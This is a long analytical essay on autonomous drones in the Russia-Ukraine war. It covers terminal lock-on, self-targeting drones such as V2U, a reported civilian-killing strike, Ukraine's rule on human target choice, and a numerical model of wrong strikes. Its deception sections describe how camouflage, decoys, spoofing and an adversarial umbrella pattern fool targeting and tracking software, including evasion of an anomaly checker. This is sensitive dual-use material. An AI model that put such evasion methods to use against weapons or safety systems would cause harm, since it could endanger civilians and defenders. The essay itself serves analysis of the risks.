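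The lock may also jump from the marked truck to another vehicle. If the operator identified four enemy trucks in a convoy and the drone hits the third instead of the second, it has still hit a target a person chose, because the choice covered the group. If the lock jumps to a bus overtaking the convoy, nobody chose the bus. That is an accident, like a shell that falls short, and commanders can weigh the risk if they know how often it happens. Neither the makers nor the defense ministry has published this error rate, although test flights could measure it.

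Finally, the operator may have marked only a blur. On a cheap wide-angle camera, a truck at 1 km covers about 2 pixels, so neither the pilot nor the software can tell an army truck from a school bus. This matters less if a reconnaissance crew has identified the vehicle on better video and told the pilot where to look. The main risk is then that the pilot marks a different vehicle from the one the crew identified. If nobody has identified the object, the pilot has chosen a location without knowing what is there. A pilot who flies by hand toward the same blur sees it more clearly as the drone approaches, and can turn away at 100 meters on seeing that it is a bus. If the pilot instead locks on early and the link then fails, the pilot loses that last, clearest look.

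### Where the human choice ends

A target is chosen by a human if a person picked out that particular object or group and the weapon can only hit it or miss. This is true even if the link is lost, and regardless of the distance at which the weapon locks on. It is no longer true if the software may substitute another object that looks similar enough.

Whether the drone attacks the target the operator chose depends in practice on how long it is set to search after losing that target. Suppose a truck moving at 10 m/s disappears behind trees. After 2 seconds it can be at most 20 meters from where it vanished, and a truck that appears in the expected place is almost certainly the same one. After 30 seconds it can be 300 meters away in any direction the roads allow. A drone that then attacks the first truck it recognizes is attacking any truck within 300 meters. Attacking a class of object in an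 area is onboard target selection, even if a pilot marked a truck at the start of the mission. An analyst quoted by UNN uses "automatic target reacquisition" for software that carries on after communication fails, a phrase that could describe either a 2-second or a 30-second search.

A strict limit would let the drone search for a second or two, only near the predicted position, and make it crash in open ground if the search fails. The drone would miss some targets as a result. Makers who advertise a high success rate have a commercial reason to set a looser limit, and an inspector couldn't tell from the outside how strict the limit is.

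The software can also influence the pilot's choice. ZIR detects possible targets automatically, and a pilot with two seconds and a weak signal may accept the first box on the screen. The pilot has still chosen in the sense that refusing was possible. But if crews accept nearly every box, what the network classifies as a truck determines what they attack. In CSIS's account of last-mile guidance, the target may come from an operator or from automatic recognition, and the guidance then works the same way.

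An operator's choice of target can also be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. A tank crossing an empty field will still be a lawful target after 100 seconds, but a car in a town may have picked up a family by then. A rule that requires only a human choice of target would therefore permit too much. A time limit that depends on the kind of target and its surroundings would come closer to protecting the operator's judgment.

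Azhnyuk's company told CSIS that terminal guidance was the first of five planned stages, and that the third would let neural networks identify and track targets by themselves. In 2026 the company's head of testing told NPR that humans select the targets. Azhnyuk said in the same article that it was "not unthinkable" for drones to designate their own targets some years from now.

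## Letting the machine choose the target after the link is lost

Terminal lock-on doesn't help a crew that loses its link before anyone has found a target. Some proponents of autonomous weapons conclude that the drone should then find one by itself. Software would have to find the target, identify it and choose to attack it, all of which people still do under terminal lock-on.

### Which attacks need a machine to choose

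Many long-range strikes need neither a link nor a choice by the machine. A Shahed on a preset route flies to coordinates that a planner entered before launch, which works for fixed targets such as refineries. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute researchers, argues that an army without satellite internet or a mesh network can attack only objects whose coordinates it already knows. It says Russia is working on onboard target selection so that its weapons can hunt vehicles too.

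The claim therefore holds only for attacks on vehicles or troops whose position nobody knows at launch, in places that no cable, relay or satellite link can reach.

An expert interviewed by UNN describes a middle course, in which the operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone then searches for the target alone. This is close to finishing an attack that a person ordered if a reconnaissance crew has just seen a particular rocket launcher in a wood, but if nobody has seen anything there, the machine is choosing the target.

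### Finding the way without satellites

A drone that searches for targets on its own in a jammed area also needs to know where it is. The usual substitute for satellite navigation is a camera that compares the ground below with stored pictures whose coordinates are known. Each match gives a position, and motion sensors estimate the drone's movement until the next match. If the wind estimate is wrong by 2 meters per second, the drone is 120 meters off after a minute, which is easy to correct, but 3.6 km off after half an hour without a match. Fog, darkness or fresh snow can cause gaps that long.

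AIN traces the method, which doesn't involve selecting a target, to the American Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s. It describes the Russian Kh-101 missile's version as a 20-kilogram unit built around an Intel processor from the same period. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job. Russia uses one, in a module called Susanin, on Geran-4 and Geran-5 jet drones and on the cheap Molniya.

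### Recognizing a target among everything else

Lock-on software runs on similarly small computers. Detecting and classifying possible targets requires a stronger one, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots and cameras. It costs a few hundred dollars, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Middlemen sell it in Russia, though Nvidia does not.

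The camera limits the search more than the computer does. The narrow camera described earlier sees a strip about 270 meters wide when it looks straight down from 500 meters, and a truck covers about 29 pixels. From 3,000 meters the strip is six times wider, but the truck shrinks to about 5 pixels. A drone that has to recognize trucks must therefore fly low and search a narrow strip at a time.

Russia's V2U, the best-known drone of this kind, flies at 60 to 100 km/h for up to two hours, according to Charter 97's *Украинцы сбили российский БПЛА V2U с искусственным интеллектом* (2026). With that camera at 500 meters, it would need about four to six hours to search a square 10 km on a side, but only 18 to 30 minutes to search a 30-kilometer stretch of road. It is therefore better suited to searching along roads and railways.

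The recognition software also has to learn from examples. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* puts the usual training set at thousands of images for broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". Much larger collections now exist. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI, according to Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*. Developers can also train the software on simulated scenes, and a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the New York Times that Russia had done so. In June 2025, Stepanenko thought that Russia still lacked a system like Ukraine's Delta network for collecting and storing data from the whole front, and that Ukraine was short of computing power and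 people with AI experience.

Even well-trained software produces false alarms. With lock-on, a pilot looks at a vehicle before marking it, whereas a searching drone tests every object it passes. Suppose an area contains 10 army trucks and 200 civilian vehicles, and the software recognizes 90 percent of the army trucks but mistakes 5 percent of the civilian vehicles for them. It will flag 9 army trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, so more than half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. The search area can matter more than the software's accuracy. On a road that civilians left months ago, the same software would make hardly any such mistakes.

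The Molfar researchers write that even a 25 percent error rate hardly matters to an army with enough cheap weapons. That is true only when the error is a failure to recognize a target. If 250 of a thousand drones fail to recognize a truck, 750 others remain. But if those 250 attack the wrong thing instead, sending more drones leads to more wrong attacks.

People are harder to classify than vehicles. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet RT, cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who advises the government on drones, as saying that Russian systems can recognize a soldier by his weapon. On the camera described above, a rifle about 5 centimeters thick covers a quarter of a pixel at 500 meters and reaches two pixels only at about 60 meters. A drone flying at 20 m/s would cover that remaining distance in 3 seconds. The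 claim is plausible for a drone hovering close by. At longer distances, the software would be reacting to a human shape, whether or not the person was armed.

### What the wreckage of V2U shows

Russia has been using V2U, or something very like it, since at least May 2025. Stepanenko reports that a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert that month observed six Russian drones with wings painted in different colors so that they could recognize one another. They carried 3-kilogram warheads, could fly 80 km, and navigated by comparing terrain. They reportedly detected and selected targets with no operator authorizing the strike. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. Stepanenko does not name the drone, but its Jetson module, laser rangefinder and navigation method all match later descriptions of V2U.

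Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026), a Ukrainian article published after a V2U drone hit an industrial district of Kharkiv on January 1, 2026, lists what specialists found inside. The Jetson sits in a Chinese minicomputer. Early examples also had a modem with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card that let a pilot fly the drone over the phone network. In September 2025 Beskrestnov wrote that he had examined a third captured drone with no modem, and therefore no communication link.

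The later version of the drone has no receiver, so nobody could steer it, stop it or approve its strikes while it was in flight. Its makers may have intended it to select targets, since navigation would need a much weaker computer. But its parts alone can't show that a particular drone picked its own target, because the same aircraft could have flown to fixed coordinates.

Beskrestnov also wrote that drones of this type had attacked crowds at a market, but he gives no place or date in the post that Телеграф quotes. If he is right, the software either mistook shoppers for soldiers or attacked people of any kind, unless the drones were flying to fixed coordinates, in which case a planner chose the market.

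V2U has no link, so its controls can't be jammed, but Ukrainian crews still shoot it down with cheap interceptor drones.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone dived toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of the building next to it and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage had concluded that no one was flying the drone. According to The Insider's summary of the Times report, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone toward a specific gas station, and its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

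The fullest account of the evidence is in Rzeczpospolita, whose reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both contained Jetson modules, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictured module was its product. Neither drone had antennas for remote control, but the Ukrainian specialists acknowledged that this proves little, since the aircraft could have been following a programmed route. Their main evidence was an unencrypted module from which they read code and stored pictures of terrain. They said the code showed that the system had learned to recognize and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

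This is better evidence than exists for any other case, because investigators examined the software as well as the hardware. It is strong evidence of what these drones can do, but weaker evidence of what this one did on July 6, since the code apparently came from other aircraft. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, and said that the strike, if the findings are confirmed, would be the first documented case of such a Russian system killing civilians. The headlines omitted that condition. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, presented the claim as fact, while Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, wrote that the strike "may be the first case" for Russia.

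Whether the drone was "fully autonomous" also depends on who chose the target. If the operators picked that gas station and the software only decided which part of it to hit, people chose the target. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognized in the city, the machine did. The public evidence doesn't establish which is true. Either way, people sent a weapon at a gas station in a city, and a working link might not have saved anyone there.

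Jamming also did not clearly force Russia to use autonomy in Zaporizhzhia. The city is 10 to 20 km from the front, and most fiber-optic crews already work at up to 25 km.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The best-known Ukrainian case is supported by much weaker evidence. In June 2026 Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test. His source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

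Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of the New Scientist article, describes ten quadcopters with an onboard AI system. They flew three to five kilometers toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to a mode the developers called "Terminator" and attacked whatever their software recognized inside a set area. The operators received no video and could not intervene. A unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and their crews found several dead soldiers and one destroyed truck. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), an early summary in English, reports two dead.

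The account is open to doubt, partly because Kokhanovskyi was not at the test. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* reports that one of Ukraine's units ran it and that he learned of the result secondhand. No video of the attacks exists. Footage from a piloted drone that arrives later can show a body but not what killed the person, since artillery and other drones were also in use on that front. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Gerald Mako, the Cambridge-affiliated researcher who wrote the article, adds that weapons without a link may leave no operator logs or video, so outsiders will find it hard to check what the weapons attacked.

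The date is uncertain too. Kokhanovskyi put the test about two years before he spoke, or mid-2024, but the Ukrainian accounts also place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. Either the date is a year off or "counteroffensive" refers to some local counterattack.

Even if every detail is true, the test shows little about how well such drones work. Hitting two soldiers and a truck would take no more than three successful drones out of ten, though "several" soldiers could mean more. By comparison, Jajcay's piloted FPVs succeeded on 43 percent of their sorties. The test also did not cover unexpected link loss, because the drones dropped their link by design on reaching the search area. Kokhanovskyi said that everything the drones found in the area would be dead, so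 the safety of anyone who was not a soldier depended only on whoever drew the area.

The evidence for an earlier case is even weaker. In 2021 a United Nations report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody has confirmed that it killed anyone.

### How much either army has fielded

In June 2025 Stepanenko concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. She found that software trained for one task, such as following a marked vehicle, was spreading, but software that can select targets and adapt to battlefield conditions was not. She expected the second kind to arrive in narrow roles, for example against armored vehicles or aircraft, while cheap piloted FPVs remained the bulk of both fleets. Her figure of fifty launches a day for the Russian swarm drone fits this, since it comes to 1,500 a month, while Ukraine alone uses hundreds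 of thousands of drones a month.

By then Ukraine had also announced such a weapon, the GOGOL-M, a "mother drone" that carries two FPVs up to 300 km. Fedorov said the system could find and strike aircraft and air defenses autonomously. Stepanenko noted that it was still in testing and that its real degree of autonomy was unclear.

In July 2026, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Matt Mande, stated that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia had come closest with its V2U drone. Yet it also calls V2U "fully autonomous" and later warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

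The two statements are compatible only if they use different standards. Bondar and Mande use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds and identifies a target and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition is much broader, and a V2U that patrols a road and dives on the first truck it recognizes would meet it but not the CSIS standard. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, met the Pentagon's definition decades ago, so the claim that "nobody has fielded this" holds only for weapons with much more general abilities.

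Evidence since July points to growing use, mostly by Russia, though some of it comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Russia's deputy defense minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said on August 28 that the army was paying special attention to AI modules that find and hit targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), a Russian state media report in Chinese. He had just been talking about FPV interceptors, so he may have meant drones that hunt other drones. In early September Beskrestnov said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine, with V2U and a new version of Molniya, and that Ukraine was not yet using the technology on a large scale. RT publicized his claim. It is more credible because it reflects badly on his own side, though he also had an interest in alarming Ukraine's government into spending more.

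Later that month Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, judged that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), she considers hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years. The Molfar researchers go further and say that existing hardware and software can already do everything without an operator, so the last step no longer depends on technology.

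Russia appears to be using weapons in combat that choose their own targets, though their numbers are unknown and they are probably a small share of its drones. Ukraine has tried them and may be testing more. The argument from jamming depends on these weapons doing better than the alternatives, but nobody has released figures for how often V2U hits anything, how often it hits the wrong thing, or how many fly until their batteries run out. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told New Scientist that human control is still both more effective and more ethical at this stage of the war. He may be wrong about long-range attacks on moving vehicles, where a pilot often can't take part.

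### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

Ukraine's defense ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, according to Главком. The speakers at the embassy event said the government requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming the target, while AI may help with everything before that. Mako reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but that can't be literally right, because the ministry ran the September 2026 trial of AI guidance for that stage. The rule appears to restrict who chooses the target but let machines steer toward it.

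The rule's legal force is unclear. Published accounts describe it as a ministry ban or a government position, and none names a law, decree or penalty. UNITED24 Media's statement that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons may mean that no such document is public. If the rule is an internal order, the ministry could relax it without a vote in parliament.

The rule seems to have had some effect. Kokhanovskyi said it was why nobody used "Terminator" mode more widely after the test. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment took no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control and does not use drones that select and strike targets alone. But Beskrestnov said in June 2026 that both sides were in the early stages of testing autonomous target choice in combat, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, a Croatian report. If Ukraine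 is testing such weapons against Russian troops, either the ban has an exception for trials or some units are ignoring it.

Pressure to loosen the rule comes mainly from industry. Kokhanovskyi, who wants the rule eased, said the authorities were discussing that possibility with defense companies. His company is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only for the last step. No official has announced a change. Fedorov, speaking earlier as digital transformation minister, called full autonomy the next step in warfare but said it would take years.

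The rule requiring human approval may be relaxed first for interceptors. A Shahed has no one on board, and a drone attacking one over open country has seconds to act and searches airspace with few civilian objects. Ukraine could permit autonomous attacks on drones and keep the ban for attacks on people and vehicles. The Octopus interceptor is designed to work without human approval of each attack, which suggests that Ukraine may already be doing so.

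### Fedorov's robots

Fedorov later became defense minister and left that post in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* reports that Zelensky dismissed him. Dovhaniuk's *Mykhailo Fedorov launches the “Army of Robots”* says he left after the prime minister resigned and after a conflict with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrsky. On September 26, Fedorov announced the Army of Robots at a technology conference in Lviv. It is a private initiative modeled on the Army of Drones, the state program he started in 2022. He describes it as an "ecosystem" that will invest in companies, build its own technology and test it with military units.

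Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months, and an assault on an enemy position to succeed without infantry within a year. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, reported similar deadlines from her interview with him. The robots would also carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded and lay or clear mines. He is aiming for a price of $10,000 to $20,000 each and thinks tens of thousands are needed, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*. At that price, 20,000 robots would cost $200 million to $400 million, compared with the $2.8 billion Ukraine set aside for attack drones in 2025.

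Fedorov's announcement does not call for machines that choose their own targets, and its AI-generated promotional video describes people controlling the systems from a safe distance. A remotely controlled robot in a trench would depend on a link to its operator, and radio signals fade quickly close to the ground. Ukraine has some evidence that remote control can work there. The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025 armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while operators controlled them from safe locations and crews reloaded them every 48 hours. A robot guarding a fixed position can use a cable that nobody has to drag across a battlefield. A robot leading an assault would have a much harder time keeping its link, and Fedorov has not said what it should do when the link fails.

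## Deceiving an autonomous weapon

The third premise of the argument from jamming is that a weapon that can finish its attack without a link does better than one that needs a link, at an acceptable added risk. That depends partly on how the enemy responds. An enemy who can't jam a drone's controls can still attack its camera, the software that interprets the picture, and its estimate of where it is. Russian troops in occupied Ukraine are already trying this with striped paint and mannequins in uniform.

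### Hiding and faking

Some measures hide the target. Smoke scatters light, so an ordinary camera records a gray cloud, though a thermal camera can often see through thin smoke. A laser or searchlight pointed at the lens can dazzle the camera by overloading its sensor. Nets and branches cover part of a vehicle and break up its outline. All of these give the software less information, so the drone usually misses the target or never notices it.

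Decoys put false targets in front of a weapon's camera. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes that armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases to mislead reconnaissance aircraft. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN that AI in drones compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't "understand" the situation as an operator does. If a plywood truck matches the examples well enough, the drone will attack it.

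Paint changes a vehicle's appearance without hiding it. A drone attacks only if its software's score for an object passes a threshold, and a truck in unfamiliar colors may score too low. Designers can lower the threshold to catch painted trucks, but then more civilian vehicles will pass it too. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, says in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that nobody would want software trained on military buses to extend that category to school buses.

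Deception can also undermine the limits that people set before launch. Suppose an officer confines a drone's search to 3 km of road that civilians have left, and a spoofed satellite signal shifts the drone's estimated position by 5 km. The drone will then search the wrong area, possibly a village. A pilot watching the video could see that the landmarks were wrong. Navigating by camera avoids satellite spoofing, though smoke can block the camera's view.

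### Striped trucks and mannequins

Since May 2026 Ukraine has stepped up its drone strikes on Russian supply trucks, some of them up to 200 km behind the front. The Russians responded by painting black-and-white stripes on trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer looks like the images used to train the drones' software. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain its software, and the Russians could then change the paint. Photographs already show one truck with swirls instead of stripes.

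Stripes tell any person watching the video that the truck is military. Humphreys says that "a human can easily detect the disguise". The paint therefore makes sense only if the Russians believe that software analyzes the video. Whether it does is disputed. Some experts suspect that the American-made Hornet drone, which Ukraine uses on these roads, can find and strike targets by itself, but a spokesman for Brave1 says a human authorizes every strike.

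The stripes might help even if he is right. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" mode, in which the operator picks an object that AI may have flagged and the drone does the rest. One operator could supervise several Hornets this way, and a busy operator may never look at a truck the software failed to flag.

UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns, which imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Other mannequins sit in small dugouts along the highways. The mannequins are supposed to attract attacks. A Hornet reportedly costs $6,000, so a fake gun truck that costs less than that pays for itself the first time a Hornet hits it. But UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the trick works.

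This kind of deception predates the striped trucks. In 2023 Russia laid tires on the wings of parked aircraft, which puzzled observers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tires as an example of simple concealment that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognize a plane. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on the ground at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

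Ukrainians use the same methods to protect civilian sites. After a drone aimed at a gas station killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, defenders propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. They knew what to disguise because investigators had read the target classes from the drones' unencrypted modules. Any drone that chooses its own targets carries its targeting criteria into enemy territory, and defenders can examine the drones that land without exploding. Encryption would make the criteria harder to extract. A remotely piloted drone reveals less because its operator chooses the targets.

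All this shows that armies expect recognition software to be easy to fool, but it is weak evidence of how often they succeed. The footage of Russian Lancets that Stepanenko reviewed shows hits on some artillery and rocket launchers, but no Lancet attacking a camouflaged target. The software may have been unable to find such targets, or Russia may not have released footage of attacks on them.

### Two experiments with numbers

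In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, mostly at the Dutch research organization TNO, measured how camouflage affects a vehicle detector. They trained the detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage (designed to work against several kinds of sensor). The detector's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how accurately it names vehicles and draws boxes around them, fell from 86.6 on bare vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

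They then used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures, and the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9. Retraining recovered 44 percent of the drop caused by camouflage without hurting performance on bare vehicles. But different kinds of camouflage needed different training, which an enemy who can switch coverings can exploit. The retraining that worked best overall lowered the score on multi-spectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9. A version tuned for that covering scored 79.8 on it, but only 64.9 on camouflaged vehicles overall.

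The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still plainly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, such as an American M1A2 tank and a Russian T-90. A drone looking down from 500 meters captures fewer pixels of the vehicle and probably does worse, but a drone that only needs to recognize "tank" has an easier task than this detector had. The experiment did not include decoys.

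The second experiment attacked tracking software, which terminal lock-on also uses. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed a computer-generated pattern on an umbrella and opened it in front of drones designed to follow a person at a fixed distance. Such a drone judges distance by the size of the box it draws around the person. The pattern makes the software shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone moves closer. When the researchers knew which tracker the drone used, their best umbrella drew it to within half a meter in every trial, with both trackers they tested. For safety, a person carried the drone along the ground in these trials, starting 6 to 12 meters away.

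The umbrella was much less effective against software it was not designed for. On recorded video, the success score averaged 54 percent against the tracker each pattern was designed for, but 4 percent against other trackers. A pattern that looked more like a standing person scored 13 percent. The researchers also tested three commercial drone models, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without having seen their software. The umbrellas still led to captures or crashes.

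An umbrella like this would not protect a soldier from an attack drone, which is trying to get closer anyway. But a printed pattern could still move the drone's tracking box, and the drone's controls follow the box. Software that checks for implausible tracking offers only partial protection. One such checker raised an alarm on 61 percent of the basic attacks, but on only 3 percent after Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern to evade it. The umbrella worked best when the attacker knew the tracking software, so captured drones are valuable to both armies, and a fleet that uses several different trackers is harder to fool.

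### Wasted drones and wrong strikes

The owner of a jammed drone usually loses only that drone. The pilot's screen fills with static, so the crew knows the attack has failed and roughly where, and can try another route or report the jammer. Some jammed drones crash into houses, but most simply miss.

A deceived drone that chooses its own targets may hit the wrong thing without its own side finding out. The Zaporizhzhia drone was not deceived, as far as anyone knows, but its crew could have learned little about its strike. According to Tom's Hardware, it flew in a group of about half a dozen aircraft, none of which emitted radio signals. It therefore could not have signalled to its crew that it had hit a wall instead of its target. Ukrainian investigators probably know more about how it performed than the people who launched it.

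An army that gets no reports back can't count its wrong strikes, so it can't tell whether its software is getting worse as the enemy adapts. It can send a piloted drone to look afterward, as the Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut reportedly did. But that drone needs a working link in the same area, and a crew with such a link could often have used it for the attack.

Software errors are also more likely to repeat. Different pilots make different mistakes, but paint that fools one drone can fool every drone running the same software. Suppose each drone has a 50 percent chance of recognizing a striped truck. If the chances are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of five drones recognizes it. If the pattern defeats the software itself, all five will fail, and sending more drones will not help.

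### Operators are fooled too

People are also easy to deceive. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Édouard Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call in January 2025, while serving in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. He pretended to be in a trench that his side might already have lost, and asked for help. The Russians were listening, and two minutes later he watched through a drone's thermal camera as two soldiers came out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. Maurin now runs a company that sells decoys, so he has a financial interest in the subject, but he says that the effect of decoys on automated classifiers is his proposal and that he has not observed it.

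Humans also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 2009, Ramos's Rangers fired on the wrong location. He thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the reports he had and flagged contradictions, though he would not let it make the decision.

Radio decoys fool both people and machines. Russia sends unarmed drones with its armed Shaheds, each carrying a reflector that gives it a radar signature close to a Shahed's. Maurin cites media reports that these decoys make up half of the aircraft in Russian attacks. Generated images could in principle also deceive planners, for example by showing a rocket launcher in an empty field. A pilot sent to attack it would be acting on false information before takeoff.

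A working link also lets an enemy try to take over the weapon. The enemy sends commands in the drone's own radio protocol with a stronger signal than the pilot's, which is easiest against cheap radios that don't check who is transmitting. Watling and Reynolds reported in 2023 that Russian infantry carried devices for hijacking drones. A hijacker could land the drone and keep it, or in principle fly it back toward its owners. Nobody can do this to a drone that has no receiver, and cables and encrypted radios make it much harder.

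International Business Times reports that developers claim self-targeting drones can be more precise than remote pilots under battlefield conditions. This is believable if "precise" means steering into the chosen object, since a tired pilot with delayed video steers badly. Choosing the right object is a different skill, and the developers don't separate the two in their claim.

Direct comparisons of people and software are rare. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) tested both on recognizing partly hidden objects. People did worse when the thing in front had a camouflage pattern, especially one matched to the surrounding scene. So did most transformers, a newer type of neural network. Older convolutional networks instead had the most trouble when the thing in front was a neutral color.

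The study is about recognizing objects in general, so it doesn't settle whether a drone pilot recognizes targets better than a drone's software. But it casts doubt on any simple rule that people see through disguises and machines don't. Which does better probably depends on the disguise. Stripes may confuse software but make a truck obvious to a person, while a net over the truck makes it harder for both to recognize. A good dummy fools both at a distance, but the pilot often gets a better look in the last few seconds, especially over a fiber-optic link.

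Requiring both the software and an operator to accept a target prevents some errors. If the software accepts 80 percent of dummies and an operator who checks the picture accepts half of those, the drones attack 40 percent of the dummies they find. However, the operator will also reject some real targets. The benefit disappears if a busy operator approves whatever the software flags.

### A worked example

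Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit flies 100 sorties and 30 of the drones lose their link before anyone has chosen a target. With remote control those 30 are wasted, and terminal lock-on can't save them because they have nothing to lock onto. With onboard target selection they can keep searching. Of the 30, 15 hit real military targets, *w* hit something else (a wrong strike), and the rest find nothing.

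To weigh these against each other, let *c* be the number of hits that a commander would give up to avoid one wrong strike. The net gain is 15 − *w* × *c*, so onboard selection pays only if *c* is less than 15/*w*:

| Wrong strikes (*w*) | Onboard selection pays only if one wrong strike counts for less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 hits |
| 3 | 5 hits |
| 5 | 3 hits |

If onboard selection would result in three wrong strikes, a commander who would give up more than five truck kills to avoid blowing up one bus should leave it off.

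Suppose *w* is 3, all of them civilian vehicles, and the enemy parks a dummy beside every real truck. If the software can't tell the difference, about half of the 15 successful drones will hit dummies. That leaves an average of 7.5 hits and 10.5 wrong strikes. The break-even point falls from 5 hits to about 0.7.

That figure overstates the harm the dummies do. A drone that explodes on a dummy in an empty field destroys only itself, and it would have been lost anyway. If only the three civilian vehicles count, the break-even point is 2.5 hits, which is still half of what it was. The right figure is between these two and depends on where the dummies stand. Russian mannequins stand along roads, and civilians share some of the roads that Ukraine attacks, so a strike on a dummy could kill someone driving past. Some of the 12 drones that originally found nothing would also explode on a dummy.

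Paint raises *w* by hiding real trucks. If stripes hide half of them from the software, hits again fall to about 7.5. The drones that miss those trucks keep searching, and if two of them target civilian vehicles, *w* rises from 3 to 5. The break-even point is then 1.5 hits. Testing, which US policy requires, can measure *w* only for the paint and decoys that the testers thought to include.

The example compares onboard selection with terminal lock-on, which is the right baseline. Suppose another 20 of the 100 sorties lose their link after the operator has chosen a target. If lock-on saves about 70 percent of them, as its makers' figures suggest, that is 14 more hits. Compared with unaided remote control, a drone with both functions gains 14 + 15 = 29 hits, and with three wrong strikes the break-even point is almost 10. But 14 of those hits don't require the machine to choose a target. Onboard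 selection adds only 15, so its break-even point is 5. A proponent who compares a fully autonomous drone with an ordinary FPV therefore nearly doubles the apparent number of hits gained per wrong strike. Operators' mistakes on the other 70 sorties don't affect the comparison, because people choose those targets under both arrangements.

If cables and relays kept the link open on 20 of the 30 sorties, onboard selection could help on only the other 10. The total gain would shrink to a third, though the break-even point might not change, since hits and wrong strikes would both fall.

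The case for autonomy is strongest where there is little else to hit, most clearly in air defense over open country. If an interceptor mistakes an unarmed Russian decoy for a Shahed, the main cost is the interceptor. Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs $2,500, while Maurin puts the decoys at under $10,000 each. Even there, decoys can do harm by using up interceptors. If 50 Shaheds and 50 decoys approach a city that has 50 interceptors, and nobody can tell them apart, about 25 Shaheds will get through even if no interceptor misses.

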